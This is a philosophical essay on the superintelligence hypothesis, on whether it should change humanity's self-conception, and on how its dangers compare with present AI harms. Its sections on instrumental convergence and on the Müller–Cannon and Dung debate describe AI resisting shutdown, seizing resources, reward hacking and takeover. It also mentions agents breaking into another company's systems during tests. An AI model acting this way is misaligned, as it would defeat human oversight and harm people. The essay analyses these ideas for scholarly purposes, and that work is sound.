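# Superintelligence, human self-understanding, and the ranking of AI's dangers

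## The superintelligence hypothesis and the two questions it raises

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the domains. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else therefore does not qualify. The superintelligence hypothesis is that the development of artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to superintelligence, and that this carries a significant probability of catastrophe for humanity.

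Anyone who takes the hypothesis seriously faces two questions. The first is whether people should revise their self-conception if machines may come to think far better than humans do. Self-conception means what human beings take themselves to be, including their rank, their distinctive powers, their control over their future and the basis of their worth. The second is whether the dangers that the hypothesis predicts outrank the harms that AI systems already cause by producing biased decisions, widening surveillance and changing the labour market.

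### From Good to Bostrom

The fear that machines will rule people is older than the computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* traces it to Samuel Butler's 1863 letter to a newspaper and Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which introduced the word "robot". Alan Turing took it up in 1951, warning that even if people stayed in charge of the machines because they could cut the power when it mattered, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019).

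The statistician I. J. Good turned the fear into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than any person could. The better machine could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good was hopeful, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Much of the later literature is about whether that condition can hold.

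For decades, people discussed the idea mostly outside universities. The novelist Vernor Vinge (in 1993) and the inventor Ray Kurzweil (in 2005) popularized it under the name "singularity". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, regretted the academic neglect and restated Good's reasoning as premises and a conclusion. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then set out at length how such a system might come about and what it might do. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book and found it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. Wilks is less impressed and argues that science fiction helped to motivate the revival. If he is right, that explains some of the idea's appeal but doesn't show that the idea is false.

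These writers predicted dates that proved too early. Good expected his machine by 2000. In a 1996 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most predictions of the last five years about the impact of AI were too low.

### How the two steps work

A person can accept that superhuman machines will arrive but reject the claim that danger follows. Kurzweil expects both superhuman machines and a good outcome, as does Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that the danger follows from the machines' arrival.

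The usual argument for the first step is the intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems design better AI systems. Chalmers breaks the argument into three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise applies only if nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop.

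An example adapted from Chalmers's paper shows how the last premise works. Suppose that a machine needs two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and a tenth more intelligent. The successor designs the next machine in one year, that machine takes six months, the one after it takes three, and the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes four years. After ten rounds, a day or two short of that limit, the machines are about a thousand times faster than the first and 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers grants that physical limits would eventually end the series, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. The rounds get shorter because each machine is faster than the last. If every round took two years, the same ten rounds would take twenty.

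Much therefore depends on whether each round of improvement is quicker than the last. Thorstad (2022) doubts this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, because good ideas become harder to find. He cites an economic review which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so that only huge increases in money and labour kept chips improving at the old pace. He also points to bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad disputes the growth rate, but grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. Slower progress might still reach superintelligence eventually and give people more time to respond, so the first step does not strictly need an explosion.

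The second step needs a reason to expect harm from a machine that nobody designed to be hostile. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, offers two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and by a final goal he means one that an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Better planning would help it calculate more decimals, but would give it no reason to replace that goal with a nobler one. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which ones real machines are likely to have, although Bostrom thinks that simple goals like this one would be easier to build in than human values.

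According to his instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, because some things help with almost any goal. He lists self-preservation, preserving one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a machine with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips could acquire resources without limit. After making them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if checking had no downside and no other action served the goal better, the machine would have no reason to stop.

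Together, the theses imply that a capable machine with an odd goal could come into conflict with people. It would have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, and it could use human beings as physical resources. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument with the further premise that designers find it hard to specify what they actually want, which explains why the goal might be odd. King Midas had the same trouble when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too.

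Critics have questioned how the word "intelligence" is used. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition hold that greater rationality brings a better grasp of what is right. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the two theses, when combined, rely on two notions of intelligence, only one of which includes moral thinking. Bostrom replies to the Kantians that a machine might lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts and still plan superbly. That seems enough to show that a dangerous superintelligence is possible, but neither thesis settles how likely one is.

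### Humanity's view of itself

The first question appears in the closing note of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, which says that AI and robotics "challenge the human view of humanity as the intelligent and dominant species on Earth". According to its introduction, AI in particular does this because people see themselves as feeling, thinking, intelligent beings, and AI's builders aim to make machines with those same features. A decentring is a change in knowledge that removes humans from a privileged place they thought they held, and writers on AI often compare this one to those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud.

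"Intelligent and dominant" covers a good deal. Someone who holds such a view of humanity may believe any or all of the following:

- Humans are the most intelligent beings on Earth.
- Reasoning is theirs alone.
- They decide their own future.
- Their worth rests on these things.

Any one of these beliefs can become false while the others stay true. In Turing's example, people can still turn off the power, so they still decide their future, but they feel humbled because they no longer rank first. A docile machine of the kind Good hoped for would have the same effect.

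A machine far short of superintelligence, even one that reasoned worse than an average adult, would refute the belief that only humans reason, and so would a reasoning animal. The belief about rank, by contrast, depends on there being a common scale for comparing people and machines. Chalmers admits that his own argument assumes such a scale and that a critic may deny that one exists.

The belief about worth is different because no test of a machine could refute it. For his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a superintelligence in his sense might have no consciousness. Someone who bases human worth on consciousness, love, or simply being human could therefore accept the entire hypothesis without changing their view of human worth, but someone who bases it on being the cleverest could not.

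### What "outranks" can mean

An optimist like Kurzweil fully faces the question about self-conception, because it arises as soon as machines surpass people. The question about priorities also depends on the second step and on what counts as a catastrophe.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Swoboda and colleagues found that both sides of the debate use the term loosely to mean "catastrophic" or "extreme", and they propose to reserve it mainly for extinction. The wider sense, which the philosopher Toby Ord uses, also includes a collapse without recovery and a dystopia without escape. The choice of definition affects the comparison of AI's dangers, because a surveillance state that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe only in the wider sense.

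Present harms, also called near-term harms, are those that AI systems already cause, such as bias, surveillance and effects on work. Face recognition, for example, lets operators identify and profile individuals in real time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to framing all of AI ethics as a discussion of risk, partly because some of the bad consequences are already happening. It also observes that people's surroundings influence which problems they find important, and suggests that superintelligence may seem more central to people in affluent and peaceful societies.

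People who rank one danger above another may mean that it is larger. The usual measure is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has an expected loss of eight million lives. Calculations like this invite the charge of fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of an enormous value can outweigh any certain moderate value.

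They may instead mean that the danger is more urgent, so that delay does more harm. In the literature on humanity's long-term future, it hardly matters whether a catastrophe comes in 3 years, 30 or 3,000, because the loss is vast in any case. The date matters a great deal for urgency, and a system that wrongs people every day deserves attention now. But a distant danger can also be urgent if the chance to prevent it comes early. Good's condition makes superintelligence a danger of this kind, because the first ultraintelligent machine would need to be docile and people might not get a second try.

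Or they may mean that the next unit of money or effort does more good there. That depends on how much others already spend and on whether anyone knows what to do. A government could consistently hold that extinction is the larger danger and still spend its next million on auditing the software that assigns welfare payments, because auditors know how to do that. A donor who thinks extinction very unlikely could also consistently pay for research on it if almost nobody else does.

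By late 2026, both questions matter outside philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an edition revised this year, reports that AI now has a clearly visible impact on the labour market, which it did not have in 2020, and that machines are beginning to read, write and review scientific papers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a command line to pursue a task over many steps, had broken into another company's systems during tests.

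### What each kind of evidence can answer

Whether people should change their view of themselves and which sense of "outranks" should guide a budget are both questions for argument. Argument can also make a prediction's assumptions explicit, as Chalmers does with his premises, but it cannot by itself show how probable those assumptions are.

Psychologists can test whether people change their view of themselves when they meet capable machines. They can show one group a text about such machines and another group a text about something else, then compare how the groups answer questions about themselves. The experiment measures how a brief exposure affects the participants, but it can't show whether a change in their view is justified.

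Surveys record what experts and the public believe, but the wording of the questions can affect the answers. Thorstad mentions a 2016 poll of machine-learning researchers in which estimates shifted moderately with the framing of the question. Even if their answers were consistent, experts would still be forecasting something that has never happened.

Observing AI systems in use provides the best evidence about present harms, which have identifiable victims and dates. It can provide only indirect evidence about extinction by AI, since there are no past cases to count. Observers can check whether today's systems already behave as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, for example by resisting shutdown.

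## Whether superintelligence would displace humans as Copernicus and Darwin did

Writers who compare AI to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin extend a list that Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, drew up in 1917. In an essay published in English as *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (1920), he tried to explain why so many people disliked his theory. He thought it hurt their pride, and that science had wounded humanity's self-love twice before.

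Copernicus struck the first blow by showing that the Earth does not stand still at the centre of the universe. People had taken that position as a sign that they were lords of the world. Darwin struck the second by showing that humans are animals. People already dominated the other animals, but they had also denied that animals could reason and claimed an immortal soul and a divine descent for themselves. Freud credited the third to psychoanalysis, which taught that much of the mind is unconscious and that the ego is therefore "not master in its own house".

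The view of humans as the intelligent and dominant species combines beliefs about rank, reasoning, control and worth. According to Freud, Darwin had already refuted the belief that only humans reason. Psychoanalysis weakened people's claim to control their own impulses, but not their claim to control the future of the species. Freud did not suggest that anything on Earth was more intelligent than humans.

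The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2008), in *Artificial intelligence's new frontier*, added a fourth revolution and credited it to Alan Turing. People are slowly accepting, he argues, that they are informational organisms, or "inforgs", who share a world made of information with many other agents, some of them engineered. In a reply to a reviewer that Oxford University Press (2014) published on its blog, he explained that he meant ordinary artefacts, "no cleverer than a toaster", which outperform people at more and more tasks, rather than superintelligence. On this view humans remain the most intelligent, but they lose a version of the belief that they are unique, because things that cannot think can now do work that used to require thought. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi calls predictions of a singularity distracting at best and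 irresponsible at worst, but he thinks it equally wrong to deny that AI has changed how people create, control and understand agency.

Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, go further. They call AI a fourth decentring and say it removes humans from the apex of intelligence. They also think humans have lost their monopoly on complex problem-solving and creative work. Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures in hours where a human team would need months or years, and AlphaGo, which defeated professional Go players. They do not claim that people have lost control of their future, and they deny that human dignity has to rest on being the most intelligent.

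Cambria and colleagues' evidence supports the claim about monopoly better than the claim about rank. They avoid claiming broad "cognitive superiority" and describe current advances as strong performance on tasks under specified conditions. Even if different systems each beat humans at a particular task, that does not show that any of them is better overall. A superintelligence would be, because it would outperform humans at nearly every task. Cambria and colleagues imagine something close to this in a thought experiment where AI reliably outperforms people in every kind of thinking, including art and ethical deliberation. Humans would then no longer rank first, but whether they still decided their own future would depend on whether the machines did what people asked.

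### The argument in steps

With superintelligence in place of current AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Scientific discoveries have already removed humans from privileged places that they believed they held.
2. Humans believe that they hold another privileged place, as the most intelligent beings.
3. Superintelligence would show that they do not hold it.
4. Losing that place would change what humans should take themselves to be.

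Conclusion: superintelligence would be a decentring like those of Copernicus and Darwin.

Each of the four premises is open to an objection.

### Copernicus and the bottom of the universe

In *The Fourth Revolution in our Self-Understanding* (2014), Floridi tells the usual story about the first premise, in which people took comfort in believing that God had placed them at the centre of the universe until Copernicus displaced them. The intellectual historian Dennis Danielson (2001), in *The great Copernican cliché*, argues that this story reverses the old picture of the universe.

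In Aristotle's physics, the Earth is at the centre of the universe because heavy things fall towards the centre and earth is the heaviest element. Most medieval writers took this position as evidence of the Earth's coarseness. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides wrote that the parts of the universe become darker and more inert nearer the centre. Thomas Aquinas called the Earth the coarsest of all bodies. Dante put hell inside it and Satan, frozen in ice, at its midpoint. In 1568, 25 years after Copernicus published his system, Montaigne still wrote that people lived in the lowest storey of the house, amid the dirt and filth of the world.

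The early Copernicans thought they were raising the Earth's status. Galileo denied that the Earth was the sump where the universe's filth collects, and said he wanted to place it in heaven. Johannes Kepler believed a moving Earth gave people the best position for studying the planets. He somewhat pitied the inhabitants he imagined on Jupiter, and supposed they had their four moons as a consolation. Danielson dates the story that Copernicus demoted the Earth to after 1640. By then the sun had replaced the Earth at the centre, so the centre seemed a place of honour, and he suspects later writers assumed it always had. One of them, the French popularizer Bernard de Fontenelle, praised Copernicus for humbling human vanity.

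Not everyone accepts this revision. Mano Singham restated Danielson's case in *The Copernican myths*, published in Physics Today. In *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*, a reader, Leonid Azaroff (2008), complained that Singham had left out facts that support the popular account. Azaroff disputes Singham's claim that the Catholic Church did not object to Copernicus at first. Even if Azaroff is right, the Church could have objected from the start and still thought of the centre as a lowly place.

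In *A Persistent Myth*, the historian Jean-François Stoffel (2022) agrees with Danielson that the centre was not a place of honour, but he finds some truth in the popular story. He says many people valued the Earth's stillness. The heavenly bodies revolved around it and supplied its needs, which suggested that the universe existed for humanity's sake. Copernicus therefore did take something away when he set the Earth moving. Danielson also accepts that the new astronomy bewildered people such as the poet John Donne and the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who was frightened by the silence of infinite space. He thinks later writers mistook this loss of security for a loss of importance.

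Someone who believes in a fourth decentring could drop Copernicus, since Darwin is a sufficient precedent and none of the other three premises concerns astronomy. But the analogy would then be a weaker guide to what to expect. Cambria and colleagues infer from the earlier shocks that societies resist such discoveries at first and later absorb them into a more mature view of the world. If few people felt demoted by Copernicus, the resistance he met had other causes, and only Darwin's and Freud's theories remain as evidence for the pattern. Freud himself classed his own theory as one of these shocks.

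Stoffel's explanation for the story's long life is that it flatters the people who tell it. They may have lost a special position in space, but they had discovered this through their own courage and intelligence, which seemed a better basis for dignity than their location. If he is right, modern people moved their pride from their position to their intellect, and superintelligence would seem worse than anything Copernicus did because it would surpass them in intellect. They could still be proud of having built it, but that pride might fade if the machine went on to design better machines without them, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

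### Minds above the human mind

Many people have never believed that humans have the best minds. Medieval Christians placed nine orders of angels between themselves and God, and Maimonides warned his readers not to think that God had created the angels for their sake. According to Stoffel, the medieval scale of beings placed humans above the stars but slightly below the spiritual beings. Such a believer would not be surprised that greater intellects exist. Freud noticed a similar exception to his second blow, Darwin's, which could not displace people who had never set themselves above animals. Small children, he wrote, see no difference between their own nature and that of animals, and neither did peoples who traced their descent to an animal ancestor.

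The premise therefore needs to be narrower. Medieval believers ranked humans first among creatures with bodies, and a superintelligence would compete for that place because it would run on physical hardware. It would also be made by people. Believers who accept a lower rank than angels do so as part of a religious order that gives humans a place and a purpose, and they have no obvious reason to accept a lower rank than a company's product. Unlike angels, a superintelligence could also compete with people for jobs.

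Some believers would reject the comparison with machines because they hold that thinking is a function of the immortal soul and that God gave souls only to humans. Turing (1950) considered this objection when he proposed his test for machine intelligence, and replied that it restricts God's power. If God could give an elephant a soul, presumably along with a brain good enough to use it, He could do the same for a machine.

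The narrower premise still holds, but the example of the angels casts doubt on the argument's last step. For centuries, people believed that angels had greater intellects than humans, yet they did not conclude that humans were worthless.

### Discovery and prediction

Copernicus and Darwin described the world as it already was, whereas superintelligence does not exist. Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr ask whether AI could inflict a fourth, "metaphysical" humiliation by ending humanity's monopoly on reason, freedom and moral standing. They conclude that the question remains hypothetical, partly because such an AI would need to be conscious.

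An obvious answer is to point to AI that already exists, as Floridi and Cambria and colleagues do. But the facts they cite show only that machines share some abilities people thought were uniquely human. The argument's most dramatic conclusion, that machines will be better than humans at nearly everything, is still a prediction. Turing saw no harm in conjectures as long as writers clearly distinguish them from proved facts, which writers on the fourth decentring do not always do.

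A better answer appeals to what is possible. Turing remarked that people would like to show that humans are *necessarily* superior, because then they would be in no danger of losing their commanding position. If a superintelligence could exist, that belief is false, even if nobody ever builds one. Humans would
 keep their position in that case, but they could no longer think that it belongs to them by nature. Thorstad's doubts about the speed of progress do not affect this answer, but someone who thinks that no machine could ever reach superintelligence will reject it.

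Another difference between the cases would remain even if the prediction came true. Copernicus and Darwin corrected beliefs that had always been false. Danielson points out that Copernicus did not actually move the Earth, which had never been at the centre. Humans were likewise already animals before Darwin. But humans really were the most intelligent beings on Earth for as long as they had no rival, and a superintelligence would make that belief false by changing the world. It would therefore displace humans more literally than Copernicus did, but it fits the idea of a decentring rather badly, since a decentring is a change in what people know.

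Cambria and colleagues conclude from existing systems that intelligence does not require biology. This modest lesson is the closer parallel to Darwin because, if it is true, it was already true in his day, though nobody knew it.

Freud knew that Aristarchus of Samos had proposed a moving Earth in the third century BC, but he dated the blow to human self-love from when the idea won general recognition. By the same reasoning, the prediction of superintelligence could hurt people's pride as soon as enough of them believed it. A mistaken prediction would hurt just as much, so the hurt is not evidence that anyone's self-conception is wrong.

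### Losing at chess, and at everything else

Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still play chess and think of themselves much as they did before. Losing to a computer does not make a player worse at chess. If being outdone by machines at other things is similar, it is hard to see why it should change what people are.

One answer is that people could bear losing at chess because they could tell themselves that chess was never what made them special. Cambria and colleagues describe a similar consolation that is no longer available. Early AI researchers mostly treated intelligence as logic, which left intuition to humans, but today's neural networks excel at modelling intuition. As an example, they offer two absurd possibilities: either all cats are male and all dogs are female, or the reverse. Logic cannot decide between them, but they say most men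 in Western culture find the second obviously more plausible, because the brain's pattern of activity for "dog" is more like its pattern for "man" than its pattern for "woman". Artificial networks also represent meanings by such patterns, so they can pick up the same analogy.

A superintelligence would surpass humans, all at once, at almost everything they could still claim to do best. That loss would be much larger than the loss at chess, but it would still be a loss of rank. Humans would still be able to reason, though they would no longer be the best at it. Only people who think of themselves mainly in comparative terms would need a new self-conception. Darwin's discovery went deeper in this respect, because he showed people where they came from and which creatures they are related to, and those facts don't depend on what any other being can do.

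Control is the exception, because people may be able to decide their own future only as long as nothing much cleverer wants to decide it for them. If so, being the most intelligent would matter even to people who never took pride in it, since they could lose their power to choose along with that position.

### Wounded pride

Turing expected some of the resistance to the idea of thinking machines to have little to do with argument. He described a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they cannot think. He wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the subject. He expected it to be strongest in intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. He did not consider the objection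 substantial enough to refute, and the dreadfulness of an outcome is indeed no evidence that it is impossible. He thought consolation would be more appropriate, and suggested that people might look for it in the transmigration of souls.

Freud thought his critics rejected psychoanalysis because it wounded their pride. After such a blow, he wrote, it was no wonder that the ego "obstinately refuses to believe" in it. Some people who expect superintelligence now explain doubts about it in the same way. When AI does something that sceptics said it never would, the sceptics name something else, and to their opponents they seem to be looking for a new reason to be proud of being human.

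In Cambria and colleagues' view, people who trivialize AI as a mere tool are protecting an image of humanity as the unchallenged centre. So are people who demonize it as a rival super-agent, because they project their own fears of dependency and loss of control onto it.

This diagnosis fits denial better than fear. People who say that no machine will ever really understand anything keep humans in first place, but those who predict that a machine will outwit humanity and take over have already given that place up. It is unclear how this prediction would serve their pride, unless they find it flattering to be worth conquering. Because the diagnosis covers both belief and disbelief in a dangerous superintelligence, it also cannot help anyone choose between them. Only people who adopt the "more mature" attitude that Cambria and colleagues recommend seem to escape it.

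Danielson suspects that modern people tell the story of Copernicus to congratulate themselves, as if showing that they are not special proved that they are. People who announce the fourth decentring may likewise enjoy feeling that they have seen through an illusion that comforts everyone else.

Even if one of these diagnoses is correct, it doesn't settle whether superintelligence is coming or would be dangerous, because a belief can be true whatever its cause. A man who is terrified of dogs may believe that his neighbour's dog bites, and he may be right. Concluding that a belief is false merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy.

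The origin of a belief can still matter, because it may remove a reason to trust the person who holds it. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no guide to the temperature, but the temperature may still be 20 degrees. Likewise, if a famous sceptic doubts superintelligence only out of pride, other people should stop treating his doubt as expert testimony. But they would have learned nothing about superintelligence, and any arguments he gave would be as good or as bad as before.

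Someone who attributes disbelief in superintelligence to pride also has to show that pride is involved. Disbelief alone does not show this, since people also disbelieve things for lack of evidence. Psychologists can test whether people who feel threatened by AI rate its abilities lower, but the result would not show what AI can do. Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion cites falling research productivity, and a reader can check the figures without knowing anything about his feelings. Bostrom argues that a machine with an odd goal would have reason to stop people from switching it off, and his argument is no weaker if the people it persuades are afraid of losing control. Turing suspected that the theological objection to thinking machines was popular because people wanted humans to be superior, but he still answered it in theological terms.

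## What human worth and purpose rest on if machines think better

Some accounts of human worth depend on how people rank against other beings, while others depend only on whether people have a certain quality. The difference is like that between being the tallest pupil in a class and being tall enough for a fairground ride. A taller pupil joining the class affects only who is tallest.

### Rank, reason, sentience and relationships

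Human worth could not rest on being the most intelligent if a superintelligence existed, but this view already had problems. Hardly anyone is the cleverest person they know, so most people's worth would have to depend on the intelligence of the best minds of the species. And if greater intelligence makes humans worth more than chimpanzees, it should also make some humans worth more than others, which few people accept. Humans have applied this principle only to animals, but it would also make a superintelligence worth more than humans.

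Immanuel Kant rested human worth on having reason at all. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguishes price from dignity. A thing has a price if something else can replace it, and dignity if nothing can. He thinks all rational beings have dignity because they can act on principles that they recognize as valid for everyone. A machine with this ability would therefore have dignity too, and humans would keep theirs. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he adds that cleverness in pursuing one's ends gives a person only a price. A superintelligence might have a much higher price than any human, but that would not affect human dignity.

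A critic could reply that reason comes in degrees, and that the most advanced machines Chalmers imagines might think no more of human reason than people think of a mouse's. John Rawls suggests an answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Likewise, anyone who can understand a moral reason and act on it has the quality that matters, however slowly they think. This seems right as long as the circle marks a real difference, such as whether a creature can ask if it is acting rightly. This standard leaves out newborn babies and some people with severe brain damage, but critics raised that objection to Kant long before AI.

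Jeremy Bentham thought the important question about animals was whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. On his view, the existence of a cleverer being would not lower human worth, because people could still suffer as much as before. A superintelligence might feel nothing, in which case it would have no competing claim. A machine that felt more than people do would pose a harder problem. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more pleasure from resources than humans do that maximizing total happiness would mean giving it all of them. People would matter as much as before but receive nothing. This problem comes from the rule for distributing resources, which someone could reject while still basing worth on sentience.

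Relationships are another possible basis for human worth. Parents wouldn't exchange their child for a cleverer one, and good friends don't replace each other for that reason either. If people matter because others love them, they would still matter if machines were more intelligent. But many people also value being needed, which depends on whether someone or something else can do better what they do. If patients could see a better doctor at any hour, they would have no medical need for their current one, who could then feel useless despite still being loved.

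### The image of God

According to the book of Genesis, God created humans in his own image. Christians have often linked this image to the intellect, which makes the account look vulnerable if machines think better than humans. If only intelligence mattered, a more intelligent machine might seem to be a better likeness of God. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), by the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education, addresses this problem and calls intelligence an essential aspect of how God created humans in his image.

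The dicasteries say a person's worth depends on inherent dignity, not on skills, cognitive achievements or success. An unborn child, an unconscious person and an older person who is suffering all have this dignity in full, so their account covers people whom Kant's leaves out. They also argue that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, who has a body, relationships, a history and a desire for truth. When applied to AI, they say, the word "intelligence" refers only to the ability to produce suitable responses. They conclude that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that its capacities are "incomparable" with the human ability to grasp reality.

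No discovery about machines could refute the answer about worth, though it requires belief in a creator. The answer about intelligence is easier to challenge. The dicasteries write that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, so it might do so later, and they note that AI lacks a physical body, though engineers can put it in a robot. Turing had already observed that believers should hesitate to limit what God could give a machine. But Christians need only the answer about worth to defend human dignity, so they could accept that a machine thinks and still hold that people matter just as much.

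The Holy See's later documents put more weight on dignity as a gift. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), by the Vatican's advisory International Theological Commission, says that people receive their infinite dignity freely rather than constructing or acquiring it. To explain human greatness, it cites the psalm in which God makes humans "a little lower than the angels", the same rank medieval Christians gave them. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI.

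On 30 October 2026, Leo told AI researchers at the Vatican that "machines are tools, not persons". According to Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, he quoted his encyclical to explain that machines feel no joy or pain and do not know from within what love or responsibility means. He also opposed giving them rights or legal personhood, because this could obscure human responsibility and leave the people they harm facing "a faceless entity". If a machine turned out to feel pain, his first argument would fail, but a company might still try to use the machine to avoid responsibility. O Dia's *'Máquinas são ferramentas, não pessoas', diz papa Leão XIV* (2026) reports that he said people have a responsibility to direct AI's uses, change them and, when necessary, reject them.

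A month later, the Vatican announced that the pope's message for Lent 2027 would be about embracing fragility. *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which the Vatican describes human limitations as "an essential dimension of our nature as creatures". If that is right, a mind without those limits would not be a better version of a human being. An atheist can agree that illness, ageing and the need for other people shape what humans care about, but would need a further reason to think that limits give people worth, since a limit can also simply be a misfortune. The theologians themselves warn against resignation to every limitation.

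### If a clever machine can want anything

Kant's account of human worth seems safe from comparison with machines, but Bostrom's orthogonality thesis threatens it in a less obvious way. Kant thought that reason not only finds the means to an end but also shows a rational being what is right and can move that being to do it. If, as the thesis allows, a machine could reason far better than any human and still have no goal but making paperclips, greater reason would not by itself lead to morality. Human reason might then also be just a tool, one that happens to belong to fairly sociable animals, and it is hard to see why a tool should have dignity.

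David Hume held roughly this view of reason in the eighteenth century. In *General purpose intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong compares the orthogonality thesis to Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent, though he applies it more narrowly. He uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency at solving problems, which is much less than Kant meant by reason. A Kantian can therefore reply that the paperclip machine has only cleverness, which Kant said has a price.

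In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) find the same ambiguity in the argument for existential risk. As they reconstruct it, the argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They think the claim about control uses "intelligence" to mean a greater version of general human ability, while the thesis uses it to mean skill at reaching whatever goal the system has. If they are right, the argument is invalid because the word changes meaning between the premises.

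Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. A chess program has superb instrumental intelligence, but it threatens nobody because it knows nothing about the world outside the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and realize that it cannot win if someone switches it off. But a mind that can do that should also be able to ask whether winning is worth it, much as an adult does when letting a small child win at chess.

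Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, much improved version of AlphaGo. For the risk argument to work, the program must be able to think that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it must be unable to think that it is responsible for its actions or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find any such line arbitrary. They accept that an AI with great instrumental skill could do serious damage if people designed or used it badly, and they say they could be wrong about the argument as a whole.

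In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung replies that being able to reflect on a goal is different from wanting to change it. A superintelligence might answer every moral question correctly, and even write excellent ethics papers, without caring about morality. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would judge any change of goal by that standard, and a change would normally mean fewer paperclips. AlphaGo+++ could therefore still rob the bank after having every thought on Müller and Cannon's list.

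People do reconsider and change their goals, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence might not. He suggests that its final goal could resemble the human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This comparison is not very convincing, because hunger strikers still feel hungry but override that drive for the sake of a cause.

Dung's better explanation comes from how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and the system learns to obtain as much of it as possible. This method can make a system very good at obtaining almost any reward, including a silly one. Some systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points, and their skill did not correct that goal. Dung admits that the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence might develop only under certain rewards. If so, its abilities would limit the goals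 it could have.

Kant's defenders might instead appeal to moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without having some motivation to do it. On this view, if there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, it would have some motivation to act on them. Dung replies that internalism concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist should conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting."

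The idea that intelligence and goals are independent offers some comfort about human worth, though not about human survival. Kantians can say that the paperclip machine, however brilliant, lacks the moral reason that gives people dignity. But they can no longer assume that enough intelligence brings moral reason with it, so they have to explain what else moral reason requires. Dung allows that intelligence and goals may be independent in AI but not in humans. That would preserve the link between intelligence and morality in people, but Kant's account covers any rational being. If people are moral because of sympathy or upbringing, they may matter just as much as Kant thought, but for a different reason.

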